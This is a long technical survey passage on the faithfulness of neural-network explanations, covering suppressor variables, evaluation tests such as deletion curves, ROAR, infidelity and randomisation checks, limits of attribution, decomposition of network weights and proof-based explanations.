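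The exact zero depends on a wide neighbourhood, because the derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. If the weight of the training cases falls off as a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the values become proportional to (0.375, 0.875, 0.25). In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs share almost no variation, and PatternLocal returns the surrogate's weights, including the suppressor's. A user who wants a more local explanation therefore has to accept one that gives more credit to the suppressor.

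PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each input, which may be scarce or confidential. It requires each position to represent roughly the same thing in every input, as it does in aligned brain scans but not in ordinary photographs.

The three-input example also exposes a weakness in the statistical association property. Knowing p without q reveals nothing about the sign of their product, so x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the class, just as x₃ is. Read literally, the property forbids assigning importance to any of the three inputs, although together they determine the class. The same is true of the XOR task in *XAI-TRIS*, whose answer key nevertheless marks both shapes as important. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear tasks may not allow a clear division between features that are related to the class and those that are not. Haufe and colleagues mention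 the hope that explanations will uncover unknown interactions between genes, but genes that matter only in combination could fail their test.

### Is it a mistake to credit a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues argue that crediting suppressors undermines all the main uses of attributions: checking models and data, making discoveries and choosing interventions. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good network will use the patient's sex to correct for that difference. A doctor who sees that sex was important may conclude that it affects the risk of the disease, or may reject the network because sex seems irrelevant.

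Checks for discrimination face a similar problem. A hiring network may give weight to a protected attribute because the attribute predicts job performance in the training data, or because the network uses it to remove the attribute's influence from another input. The importance score does not distinguish between these reasons. Changing a suppressor may change the network's output, but it cannot change the actual outcome that the network is trained to predict.

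The argument for crediting x₂ follows from the definition of faithfulness. The network computes 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂, so an explanation that leaves out x₂ gets the formula wrong. Wilming and colleagues grant that knowing which inputs strongly influence the network may help with debugging, and Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, to drop the rest.

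Such a list can also be useful in practice, even when it credits a suppressor. Suppose a hospital installs the seizure detector in a room where the two sensors pick up unrelated interference of the same strength as before. The network still subtracts the second signal, so its accuracy drops to 81%, lower than if it had never used the second sensor. An engineer who had seen only the activation pattern, which assigns zero to x₂, would have no reason to check that sensor.

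### Editing an input and changing the world

An even simpler case, also from the 2014 paper, separates the two positions. Let X₂ be independent of the class Y, and let

X₁ = Y − X₂

The sum X₁ + X₂ equals Y, so a model with weights (1, 1) is always right. The gradient gives both inputs the same importance, even though the model's output, Y, is independent of X₂. The activation pattern gives X₁ a value of 1 and X₂ a value of 0.

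Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They add that intervening on X₂ would not affect the model's output. Whether that is true depends on the intervention. Suppose that Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so that X₁ = −2 and the output is 1:

| Change | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Someone sets X₂ to 0 in the data file | −2 | 0 | −2 |
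| The interference itself drops to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Editing X₂ alone changes the network's output and even the predicted class. When X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes with it and their effects cancel, so the output stays the same. The gradient, occlusion and SHAP with marginal removal all correctly describe the effect of editing X₂ alone, but a scientist who uses them to predict the effect of a change in the world will be wrong.

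The first kind also matters outside a computer, because a sensor can fail. If the second sensor goes dead and records 0 while the interference continues, the first sensor still reads −2, and the network gets the class wrong exactly as it did with the edited file. The effect on the network's answer depends on whether a change affects the interference, which reaches both inputs, or only one sensor's recording of it.

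Both sides are right, but about different claims, because the output depends on X₂ when X₁ stays fixed but does not vary with X₂ in the data. An input with a large weight and a pattern value near zero may be a suppressor, so a disagreement between a gradient and an activation pattern can help identify one.

Wilming and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of evidence by keeping only the features that a conventional method highlights and that are also associated with the class. For the two sensors, this correctly leaves only x₁. For the three-input example, it removes all three inputs, because each is informative only in combination with others. A scientist who finds an important input with no association of its own can check whether it is correlated with another input among cases of the same class. In the two-sensor example that correlation is 0.8, which suggests shared noise. But in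 the three-input example x₁ and x₂ are also correlated, through d, so the scientist cannot tell a suppressor from an input that carries part of the signal without also knowing how the data were generated.

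## Can faithfulness be measured without a known answer?

Scientists working with real heart traces or DNA sequences usually have no formula for the class and no pattern that they planted in the data themselves. Researchers have therefore devised tests that need only the network, the data and the explanation. Most change the input and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies, while a few change the network instead.

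### Deleting and inserting features

The full deletion test produces a curve. The researcher ranks the features by importance, then replaces them with their baseline values one at a time, starting with the most important, until all are replaced. She records the output after each replacement. A good ranking makes the output fall early, which leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in order of importance, so a good ranking makes the output rise early.

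For the network min(1, x₁ + x₂), the input (1, 0.5) and the baseline (0, 0), the two possible rankings give these outputs:

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Outputs during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| x₂ first | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

The ranking with x₁ first scores better on both tests. The scores depend only on the order of the features, so integrated gradients (2/3, 1/3) and Shapley values (3/4, 1/4) get the same score. The attribution (100, −99) would also get that score, even though its magnitudes are unreasonable.

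A good curve shows that the output depends on the top-ranked features when the researcher removes them in that particular way, but it may not show what the network relies on in real inputs. For example, a network trained on whole X-rays has had no training images with a grey square over the hip. If its score falls when the square is added, the square may have hidden the evidence, or its sharp edges may have changed the output. Comparing the curve with that of a random ranking helps only a little, because scattered grey pixels and solid grey patches differ from real images in different ways. A method also scores better on this test if it ranks a suppressor highly, since the network performs worse without it.

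### Removing features and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem of unfamiliar inputs with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The test blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images so that blank pixels are no longer unfamiliar. The explanation method passes if this network is much less accurate than one retrained after random pixels are removed. On photographs, many popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random selection.

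Passing the test shows that the removed pixels carried information about the class that the remaining pixels could not replace. This is a property of the data, and the original network may not have used that information. Suppose two protein binding sites, A and B, always occur together and the original network checks only A. A correct explanation highlights A. A new network trained on the sequences with A removed learns to detect B and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test.

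The holes can also reveal the class. In the linear task of *XAI-TRIS*, a perfect explanation would mark a T in one class and an L in the other. Blanking out those pixels leaves a T-shaped or L-shaped hole in the noise. The new network can classify the images by these holes, so its accuracy may hardly fall even though the explanation was perfect.

### Predicting how the output will change

Deletion curves ignore the size of an attribution. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes it into account. Shanklin and colleagues give the formula as

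infidelity = E[(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

The researcher chooses a distribution of changes I to subtract from the input. The sum is the fall in output that the attributions φᵢ predict, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower values are better.

For the network min(1, x₁ + x₂) and the input (1, 1), removing one binding site changes nothing, while removing both lowers the output by 1. The table gives the infidelity of three attributions:

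| Changes tried | (0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site removed at a time | 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Both sites removed | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| All three removals equally often | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 |

The gradient and occlusion both give (0, 0) here, and integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (1/2, 1/2). Each pair of methods gets a perfect score in one row. In the last row, an attribution that none of these methods produces scores better than all of them.

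Low infidelity shows that the attributions predict the size and direction of the network's response to the chosen input changes. The choice of changes can determine which explanation method scores best. Very small changes favour the gradient, which by definition predicts the network's response to them almost perfectly. Large changes create inputs unlike the training data.

### Randomising the network

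Another test checks whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heat maps. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize individual examples. If a map looks much the same after either change, it cannot show what the original network learned about the class.

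An edge filter such as Laplace would fail a test that randomizes the network's layers, because its output doesn't depend on the network. Guided backpropagation also did badly, since randomizing the layers near the output hardly changed its maps. But in a different kind of network, it had the highest average score for locating patterns in molecules.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful, because a method that gave every attribution the wrong sign would produce maps that change just as much as the correct ones when the weights are randomized. Failing is stronger evidence that a method is unfaithful, but whether it fails depends on how the researcher compares the maps. Gradient × input, for example, multiplies the gradient by the image, so an outline of the image can remain visible even when the weights are random.

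### Why the tests disagree

A researcher who runs several of these tests may find that each prefers a different explanation. Shanklin and colleagues construct a small case with four features, all present in the input and all absent in the baseline. The model's output depends on which features remain:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
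| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |

They then score three explanations of the full input by infidelity, removing one feature at a time, and by two tests that use only the two highest-ranked features. Sufficiency measures how much output is lost when only those two remain. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when those two are removed:

| Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
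|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different explanation first, even though all the scores are computed correctly. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12 points, more than removing any other single feature, so the explanation that assigns it 12 ranks first on infidelity. But keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of just 1, so the same explanation ranks last on sufficiency.

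To show where such tests differ, Shanklin and colleagues describe each one by three choices:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs whose outputs the test compares with the original output.
- The assessment determines what counts as a good response from the model, such as a large fall in output or a fall that matches the prediction.
- The aggregation combines the assessments into one score, usually as an average and sometimes as a correlation.

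In a deletion test, for example, the comparisons are the inputs without the top feature, without the top two, and so on. The assessment is the fall in output, and the aggregation is an average. Shanklin and colleagues break down eight tests in this way. Two check whether attributions match the changes in output, three check whether disturbing the top features lowers the output, and three check whether keeping the top features preserves the output. ROAR does not fit the scheme because it replaces the model.

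The tests disagree because they check different claims, so more accurate measurement would not remove the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues' main example is a bank that must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons named.

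Measuring the effect of correcting one problem at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two problems is enough for a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. A biologist choosing a single mutation to try needs to know the effects of single changes, whereas one who wants to know whether a set of sites is enough for binding needs a sufficiency test. Either can get a clear answer if she decides on the question before she sees the scores, but running all the tests and reporting only the most flattering result gives very little evidence that an explanation is faithful.

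### Removing features realistically

More realistic replacements for the removed parts of an input could at least avoid giving the network unfamiliar inputs. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) try this in *GRAIL* on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They divide each heartbeat into regions that cardiologists already use: the P wave, the QRS complex (the sharp spike when the main chambers contract), the T wave and the background. To remove a region, GRAIL replaces it with a plausible generated one that fits the neighbouring signal. It then averages each region's effect on the output over many orders of removal, much as Shapley values do.

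Menadjiev and colleagues score GRAIL and 12 other methods by the rank correlation between the attributions and the changes in output when regions are missing. They do so once with regenerated regions and once with a cruder replacement that makes no attempt at realism. The table gives some of the results for artificial signals and for 100 real heartbeats:

| Method | Artificial, realistic | Artificial, crude | Heartbeats, realistic | Heartbeats, crude |
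|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Kernel SHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |
| WindowSHAP (Shapley values for stretches of time) | −0.268 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.517 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | −0.293 | 0.530 | 0.427 | 0.266 |

On the artificial signals, changing the replacement alone moved GRAIL from first place to last. On the heartbeats, GRAIL came first with realistic removal, but eight of the 12 other methods beat it with crude removal. The paper's claim that GRAIL still comes first on real data with the kind of removal its competitors use is therefore wrong for these heartbeats.

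Each comparison favours methods that fill gaps the way its test does. GRAIL computes its attributions with the same kind of regenerated region as the realistic test, while most of its competitors use flat lines, averages or noise. Menadjiev and colleagues call this danger "teaching to the test" and report both scores because of it. They also checked whether real signals vary as much as the generator predicts. The mismatch was 0.23 to 0.40 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, so the regenerated regions may look plausible but vary too much or too little.

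The same experiments show that a faithfulness score may have little to do with plausibility. One network detected left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. When the explanations covered the patient's age and sex as well as the signal, age ranked first in 62.5% of cases. The region that cardiologists would expect ranked first in only 32.5%, down from 57.5% when the explanations covered the signal alone. The realistic faithfulness score nevertheless stayed at 0.60.

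A network can also be trained so that missing features are familiar to it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train a language model to reconstruct text with a random share of the words missing. The model learns what "no information at this position" means, so its developers claim that inputs with deleted words are familiar to it by construction. This training does not help a scientist explain a network that somebody else has already trained. If she trains a new one with missing inputs, she faces the same problem as with ROAR, because the network she can test is no longer the one she wanted to explain.

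### Signals that nobody suspects

A more practical test than these scores is whether an explanation would have warned the hospital in New York that its fracture network depended on the scanner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks with hidden faults of this kind, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

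The spurious score tests whether a network really used the signal. It is calculated on images that lack the signal and that the network did not assign to the marked class, and it measures how often adding the signal switches the prediction to that class. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 85% and as normal if its score was below 10% for every signal and class.

When a user knew which visible signal to look for, attributions could confirm that a network relied on it. They worked less well for the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a signal that a normal network ignored.

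Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user without suspicions by comparing explanations of faulty and normal networks on images that did not contain the signal. The differences were too small to identify the faulty networks reliably. This test is hard for any attribution method because the images contain no tag to highlight. A real user might come across tagged images by chance, but would still have to recognise the tag as a problem.

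They therefore also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a network that recognised dog breeds. Some saw gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the image, some saw scores for how much the network depended on concepts such as stripes, and some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. When participants had not been warned about spurious signals, none of the explanations helped them detect that the network relied on one. When they had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible signals. A radiologist might notice more on an X-ray than these participants did on photographs of dogs, but she would have no advantage with a signal she had never thought of.

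*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. According to its subtitle, some post hoc explanations may effectively detect unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But even if explanations of faulty and normal networks differ measurably, a scientist usually has only one network and does not know whether it is faulty.

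### What an attribution cannot reveal

For some questions, even a correctly computed attribution is mathematically limited in what it can reveal. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the theorem covers SHAP only with marginal removal.

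The theorem concerns how a network behaves close to an input, such as whether slightly raising a feature would raise the output. It assumes that the baseline reaches beyond this neighbourhood. It also assumes that the network could be any member of a class of functions rich enough that a function can change elsewhere while staying the same near the input. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

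Suppose someone sees only the attributions and has to decide between two answers, "the output rises" and "the output falls". Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all networks whose output rises, that she gives the right answer, and let the specificity be the same for networks whose output falls. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing.

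Three functions of a single input show how the proof works. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| min(2x₁, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x₁ − 4 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Near the input, the function x₁ rises, min(2x₁, 1) stays constant and the last function falls. All three have the same outputs at 0 and at 1, so completeness gives them the same attribution. Adding terms for other inputs does not change this, because integrated gradients and SHAP treat each term of such a sum separately.

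The general proof works the same way. We can change the function between the input and the baseline to give the attribution any value, without changing the function's behaviour near the input, so every attribution is compatible with every local behaviour. If a reader who sees an attribution of 1 answers "rises" with probability p, she is right with probability p for the function that rises and 1 − p for the function that falls, and these probabilities always add up to 1.

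The theorem limits what a reader can infer from integrated gradients and SHAP, both of which satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they describe the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is also about the worst case. If a network is almost linear between the baseline and the input, the attribution does show whether the output rises near the input, but the attribution alone cannot show whether the network is almost linear there. Integrated gradients can still do what they were designed to do, which is to divide the difference in output from the baseline among the input features.

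The limit applies to the attributions, not to the network, which anyone with access can run again. Evaluating the three functions at 1.1 shows which one rises, which stays constant and which falls. Answering a question about a whole neighbourhood takes more evaluations. If an unwanted behaviour occurs in 1% of the neighbourhood, the probability that 300 random points all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then answering it by evaluating the network repeatedly, which can work better than many more complicated attribution methods.

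A direct test still needs realistic inputs for its results to apply to real data, and it needs a specific question. For example, the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues tests whether adding a hospital tag to an X-ray changes the prediction. This requires no heat map, but someone must first suspect that the model uses the tag.

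## Can a small network's decision function be taken apart exactly?

Running a network on sampled inputs leaves all the other inputs untested. If the network is small enough to write out, algebra can cover every possible input. The following network has two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f = h₁ − 2h₂

For inputs of 0 and 1, it computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1:

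| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the network assigns an input to class 1 if f exceeds 1/2.

### Linear regions

Both hidden units depend only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, and each has one value of s at which it switches on. Between these values, f is exactly linear. A part of input space in which a ReLU network is a linear function is called a linear region, and f has three:

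| Region | Units switched on | f |
|---|---|---|
| s below 0 | None | 0 |
| s between 0 and 1 | h₁ | s |
| s above 1 | h₁ and h₂ | 2 − s |

This describes f completely and exactly for all real inputs. The output exceeds 1/2 wherever s lies between 1/2 and 3/2, so class 1 is a diagonal strip, a shape that cannot be seen from the four binary inputs alone. The strip contains (0.6, 0.6), although rounding the inputs and applying exclusive-or would give class 0.

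Such a list is rarely practical for a larger network. Each ReLU is either on or off, so n hidden units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Not all of them can occur. Here, for example, h₂ is never on without h₁. For a single hidden layer with n units and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. With 50 hidden units and 13 inputs, this comes to about 527 billion. Additional layers can make the number grow even faster. If we double f and pass the result through the same two units again, the output has four sloping pieces between s = 0 and s = 2 instead of two. Each further pass doubles the number of pieces, so 30 passes, with only 60 hidden units in total, produce more than a billion.

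A trained network may have far fewer regions than the maximum. The formula for the region around one input is easy to find, because running the network on that input shows which units are on. Listing all the regions and making sense of the list is difficult.

### Main effects and an interaction

For binary inputs, a single formula can replace the list of regions. It consists of main effects, which are terms that depend on one input, and an interaction, a term that depends on both. Measured from (0, 0), the formula is

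f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

Each input adds 1 when it is switched on alone, and the interaction subtracts 2 when both are on. Measured around (1/2, 1/2), the average of the four inputs, the same function is

f = 1/2 − 2(x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

Now there are no main effects. Whatever the value of x₁, the output averages 1/2 over the two values of x₂, so changing x₁ doesn't change this average.

Both formulas are exact, and multiplying out the second gives the first. If we measure from a reference point (a₁, a₂), the main effect of x₁ has the coefficient 1 − 2a₂ and that of x₂ has 1 − 2a₁. Suppose x₁ and x₂ represent two mutations and f is the activity of a protein. A biologist who starts from the unmutated protein finds that either mutation raises its activity. If she starts from the double mutant, she finds that restoring either site raises it, so each mutation appears harmful. If she averages over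 all four variants, she finds that neither mutation has an effect of its own. A decomposition can therefore be exact without being unique. The interaction coefficient is −2 for every reference point only because there are just two inputs. With a third input, the interaction between two of them can also depend on the reference point.

The formula contains more information than an attribution does. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), each input's Shapley value is its main effect plus half the interaction, or 1 − 1 = 0, so the attribution doesn't show that either effect exists.

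However, the formula is exact only for the four pairs of binary inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), it gives 0.5, while the network outputs 1. The formula also grows quickly with the number of inputs, because a function of d binary inputs can have 2ᵈ terms, more than a million for 20 inputs.

### Reading a bilinear layer

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes functional interpretation, which concerns the whole function from input to output, from mechanistic interpretation, which concerns the operations that produce it. Main effects and interactions are functional because one can calculate them from the outputs alone, whereas a mechanistic account has to start from the weights.

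This is easiest if the network has no ReLUs. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. The output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and a symmetric matrix B contains all the coefficients:

output = Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Linear algebra can rewrite any such sum using the eigenvectors vₖ of the matrix, which are directions at right angles to each other, and their eigenvalues λₖ:

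output = Σₖ λₖ(vₖ · x)²

Each term depends on how far the input extends in one direction. A term counts towards the class if its eigenvalue is positive and against it if its eigenvalue is negative.

A bilinear unit that multiplies x₁ − x₂ by itself also computes exclusive-or on binary inputs. Its matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with these eigenvectors:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Contribution to the output |
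|---|---|---|
| (1, −1)/√2 | 2 | (x₁ − x₂)² |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 0 |

The bilinear network therefore depends only on the difference between the inputs, whereas the ReLU network depends only on their sum. The two agree on all four binary inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) the bilinear network gives 0 and the ReLU network gives 1. The eigenvectors exactly describe one network that computes exclusive-or, but other networks can compute it differently.

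Eigenvectors are unique, apart from their sign, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal. But because they are always at right angles to each other, they may mix two patterns that overlap. Stacking two bilinear layers produces products of four inputs, which a single matrix cannot represent. The method also requires the network to be built from bilinear layers, so it gives no exact account of an existing ReLU network.

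### Splitting the weights into parts

For existing networks, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose splitting the weights themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the weights as a sum of parts and adjusts the parts to meet three objectives:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the network's weights. This is a narrower requirement than a faithful explanation, because it does not concern what anyone says about the parts.
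- Minimality: for any one input, as few parts as possible reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each part has a low rank, which means that it takes in and passes on only a few combinations of numbers. The weights that lead into h₁ and h₂ have rank one, for example, because they pass the same sum, x₁ + x₂, to both units.

For each input, APD estimates the importance of every part from gradients, keeps the k most important parts and trains them to match the network's output on their own. It therefore depends on an attribution method and has the weaknesses of such methods.

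Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models. One compresses 5 inputs into 2 hidden dimensions, or 40 inputs into 10, and then reconstructs them. This works because few inputs are active at once. Each input has its own column of weights, so a correct decomposition should have one part per column. The parts APD found pointed in almost the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. But they were only 89% and 94% of the correct length.

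Another model uses 50 hidden units to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. Braun and colleagues obtained a part for each function, although some parts also helped compute another function. When they spread the 50 units over two layers, more parts combined two functions.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with a direct test. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trained a small auxiliary network to estimate, for every input, how necessary each piece is, from 0 to 1. They then multiplied each piece by a random number between this estimate and 1, and required the output to stay the same. Unnecessary pieces can therefore shrink by any amount, in any combination, without changing the output.

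The exclusive-or network shows why the combinations matter. For the input (1, 1), h₁ contributes 2 to the output and h₂ contributes −2. Removing h₂ alone raises the output from 0 to 2, but removing both units leaves it at 0, so someone who only removed them together would conclude that neither is necessary.

On the model that reconstructs its inputs, the new method achieved cosine similarities of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the correct ones. On the model with 100 functions, the two methods gave different results for the weights leading out of the hidden units. APD produced 100 parts, roughly one per function, while the new method produced 50 pieces that acted together, which amounts to a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k, and their own decomposition reproduced the original computation more closely. But they did not know beforehand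 which answer was right, and their method also produced roughly one piece per function when they penalised necessary pieces too heavily. The number of parts can therefore depend on a setting, even in a network with only 50 hidden units.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a further variant, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for parts that reconstruct gradients instead of the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues replaced the random reductions with the most damaging ones and applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the result has 38,912 rank-one pieces and only partially meets the requirement about removing pieces in any combination.

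At this scale, the pieces and a remainder still add up exactly to the weights, but the pieces vary with the random starting point. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report that decompositions of this language model from different starting points had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, even when each piece was matched with its closest counterpart. They instead decompose only what the network does with selected inputs. When they selected 3 of the 100 inputs in the toy model, they recovered exactly three parts of the incoming weights.

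### Explanations with a proof

Logic can establish what a network does over a whole region without splitting up the weights. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, define a space explanation as a condition φ that guarantees a class c:

for every possible input x: φ(x) ⇒ the network assigns x to c

The guarantee also covers inputs that appear in no dataset. Suppose the inputs of the exclusive-or network can take any value from 0 to 1. Two valid explanations of why (1, 0) belongs to class 1 are:

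x₁ > 1/2 and x₂ < 1/2

1/2 < x₁ + x₂ < 3/2

The condition with a separate interval for each input covers a quarter of the possible inputs, while the condition on the sum covers three quarters, which is every input in the class. Earlier methods with proofs produced only intervals or single points, so they could not express relationships between inputs.

For larger networks, Labbaf and colleagues use a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. They ask it for an input that equals the one to be explained but belongs to a different class. No such input exists, and the solver proves it. From the proof, a technique called Craig interpolation extracts a more general condition that still rules out every other class. One version of the procedure gave these averages:

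| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Seconds per explanation | Conditions per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.04 | 51 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40, in three layers | 0.30 | 46 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 10 | 209 |

A network the size of the heart attack network can have at most 527 billion linear regions. The solver still needed only a fraction of a second, because it can prove a claim about one class without listing all the regions.

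An explanation with 51 conditions is hard to read. Removing every unnecessary condition reduced the average to 3.8 for the heart attack network but raised the time to 17 seconds. For the other two networks, it did not finish within the two hours allowed for each dataset. A proven explanation can still be uninformative. Another version of the procedure left every input fixed at its original value, so its explanation of a patient's risk applied only to patients with exactly the same measurements.

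Labbaf and colleagues also computed interval explanations for the heart attack network. These took 0.53 seconds and loosened 79% of the inputs on average, whereas the new method loosened all of them. But the two methods covered overlapping regions, neither of which contained the other, so the new explanations were not simply more general.

The trouble with finding the shortest explanation is partly a matter of principle. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, determined how hard it is to answer four questions about classifiers with binary inputs:

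| Question | One neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to flip to change the class? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are these inputs enough to determine the class? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that determines the class? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the others give class 1? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

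Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

For a single neuron, it is easy to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the class, because each input contributes separately to the sum. One can fix the inputs that support the class most strongly, one after another, until no setting of the rest can reverse it. In a ReLU network, the effect of an input can depend on the others, so one must check every setting of the remaining inputs for each candidate set. This two-level search places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

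These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to explain. Labbaf and colleagues make the task easier by accepting any valid explanation rather than requiring the smallest. Barceló and colleagues also prove a result suggesting that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones, but they do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of interpretability.

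### One neuron that sorts jets

In particle physics, a single neuron is enough for one realistic problem, and theory predicts its weights. The problem is jet tagging, or classifying a spray of particles in a collider by the particle that started it. *Towards Machine Learning Analytics for Jet Substructure* (Kasieczka, Marzani and colleagues, 2020) considers jets started by a quark or a gluon. Both emit further gluons at rates proportional to a constant called the colour factor, which is C_F = 4/3 for quarks and C_A = 3 for gluons.

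The inputs summarise these emissions. A program traces a jet back to its origin, always following the branch with more momentum, and gives each emission a value that increases with its angle and its share of the momentum. The input T₁ is the sum of all the values, T₂ leaves out the largest, T₃ leaves out the two largest, and so on up to Tₙ.

No classifier can do better than one based on the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. Kasieczka and colleagues calculated this ratio in the leading-logarithmic approximation, which keeps only the dominant terms of the theory. The logarithm of the odds that a jet started from a gluon is

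n × log(C_A/C_F) − k × (C_A − C_F) × log²Tₙ

where k depends on the strength of the force that binds quarks. Only Tₙ appears in the formula. The neuron computes the logit

a₁L₁ + a₂L₂ + … + aₙLₙ + b

If each input Lᵢ is log²Tᵢ, the two expressions match when

a₁ = … = aₙ₋₁ = 0

aₙ = −k × (C_A − C_F)

b = n × log(C_A/C_F)

With three inputs, b is 3 × log(2.25), or about 2.43.

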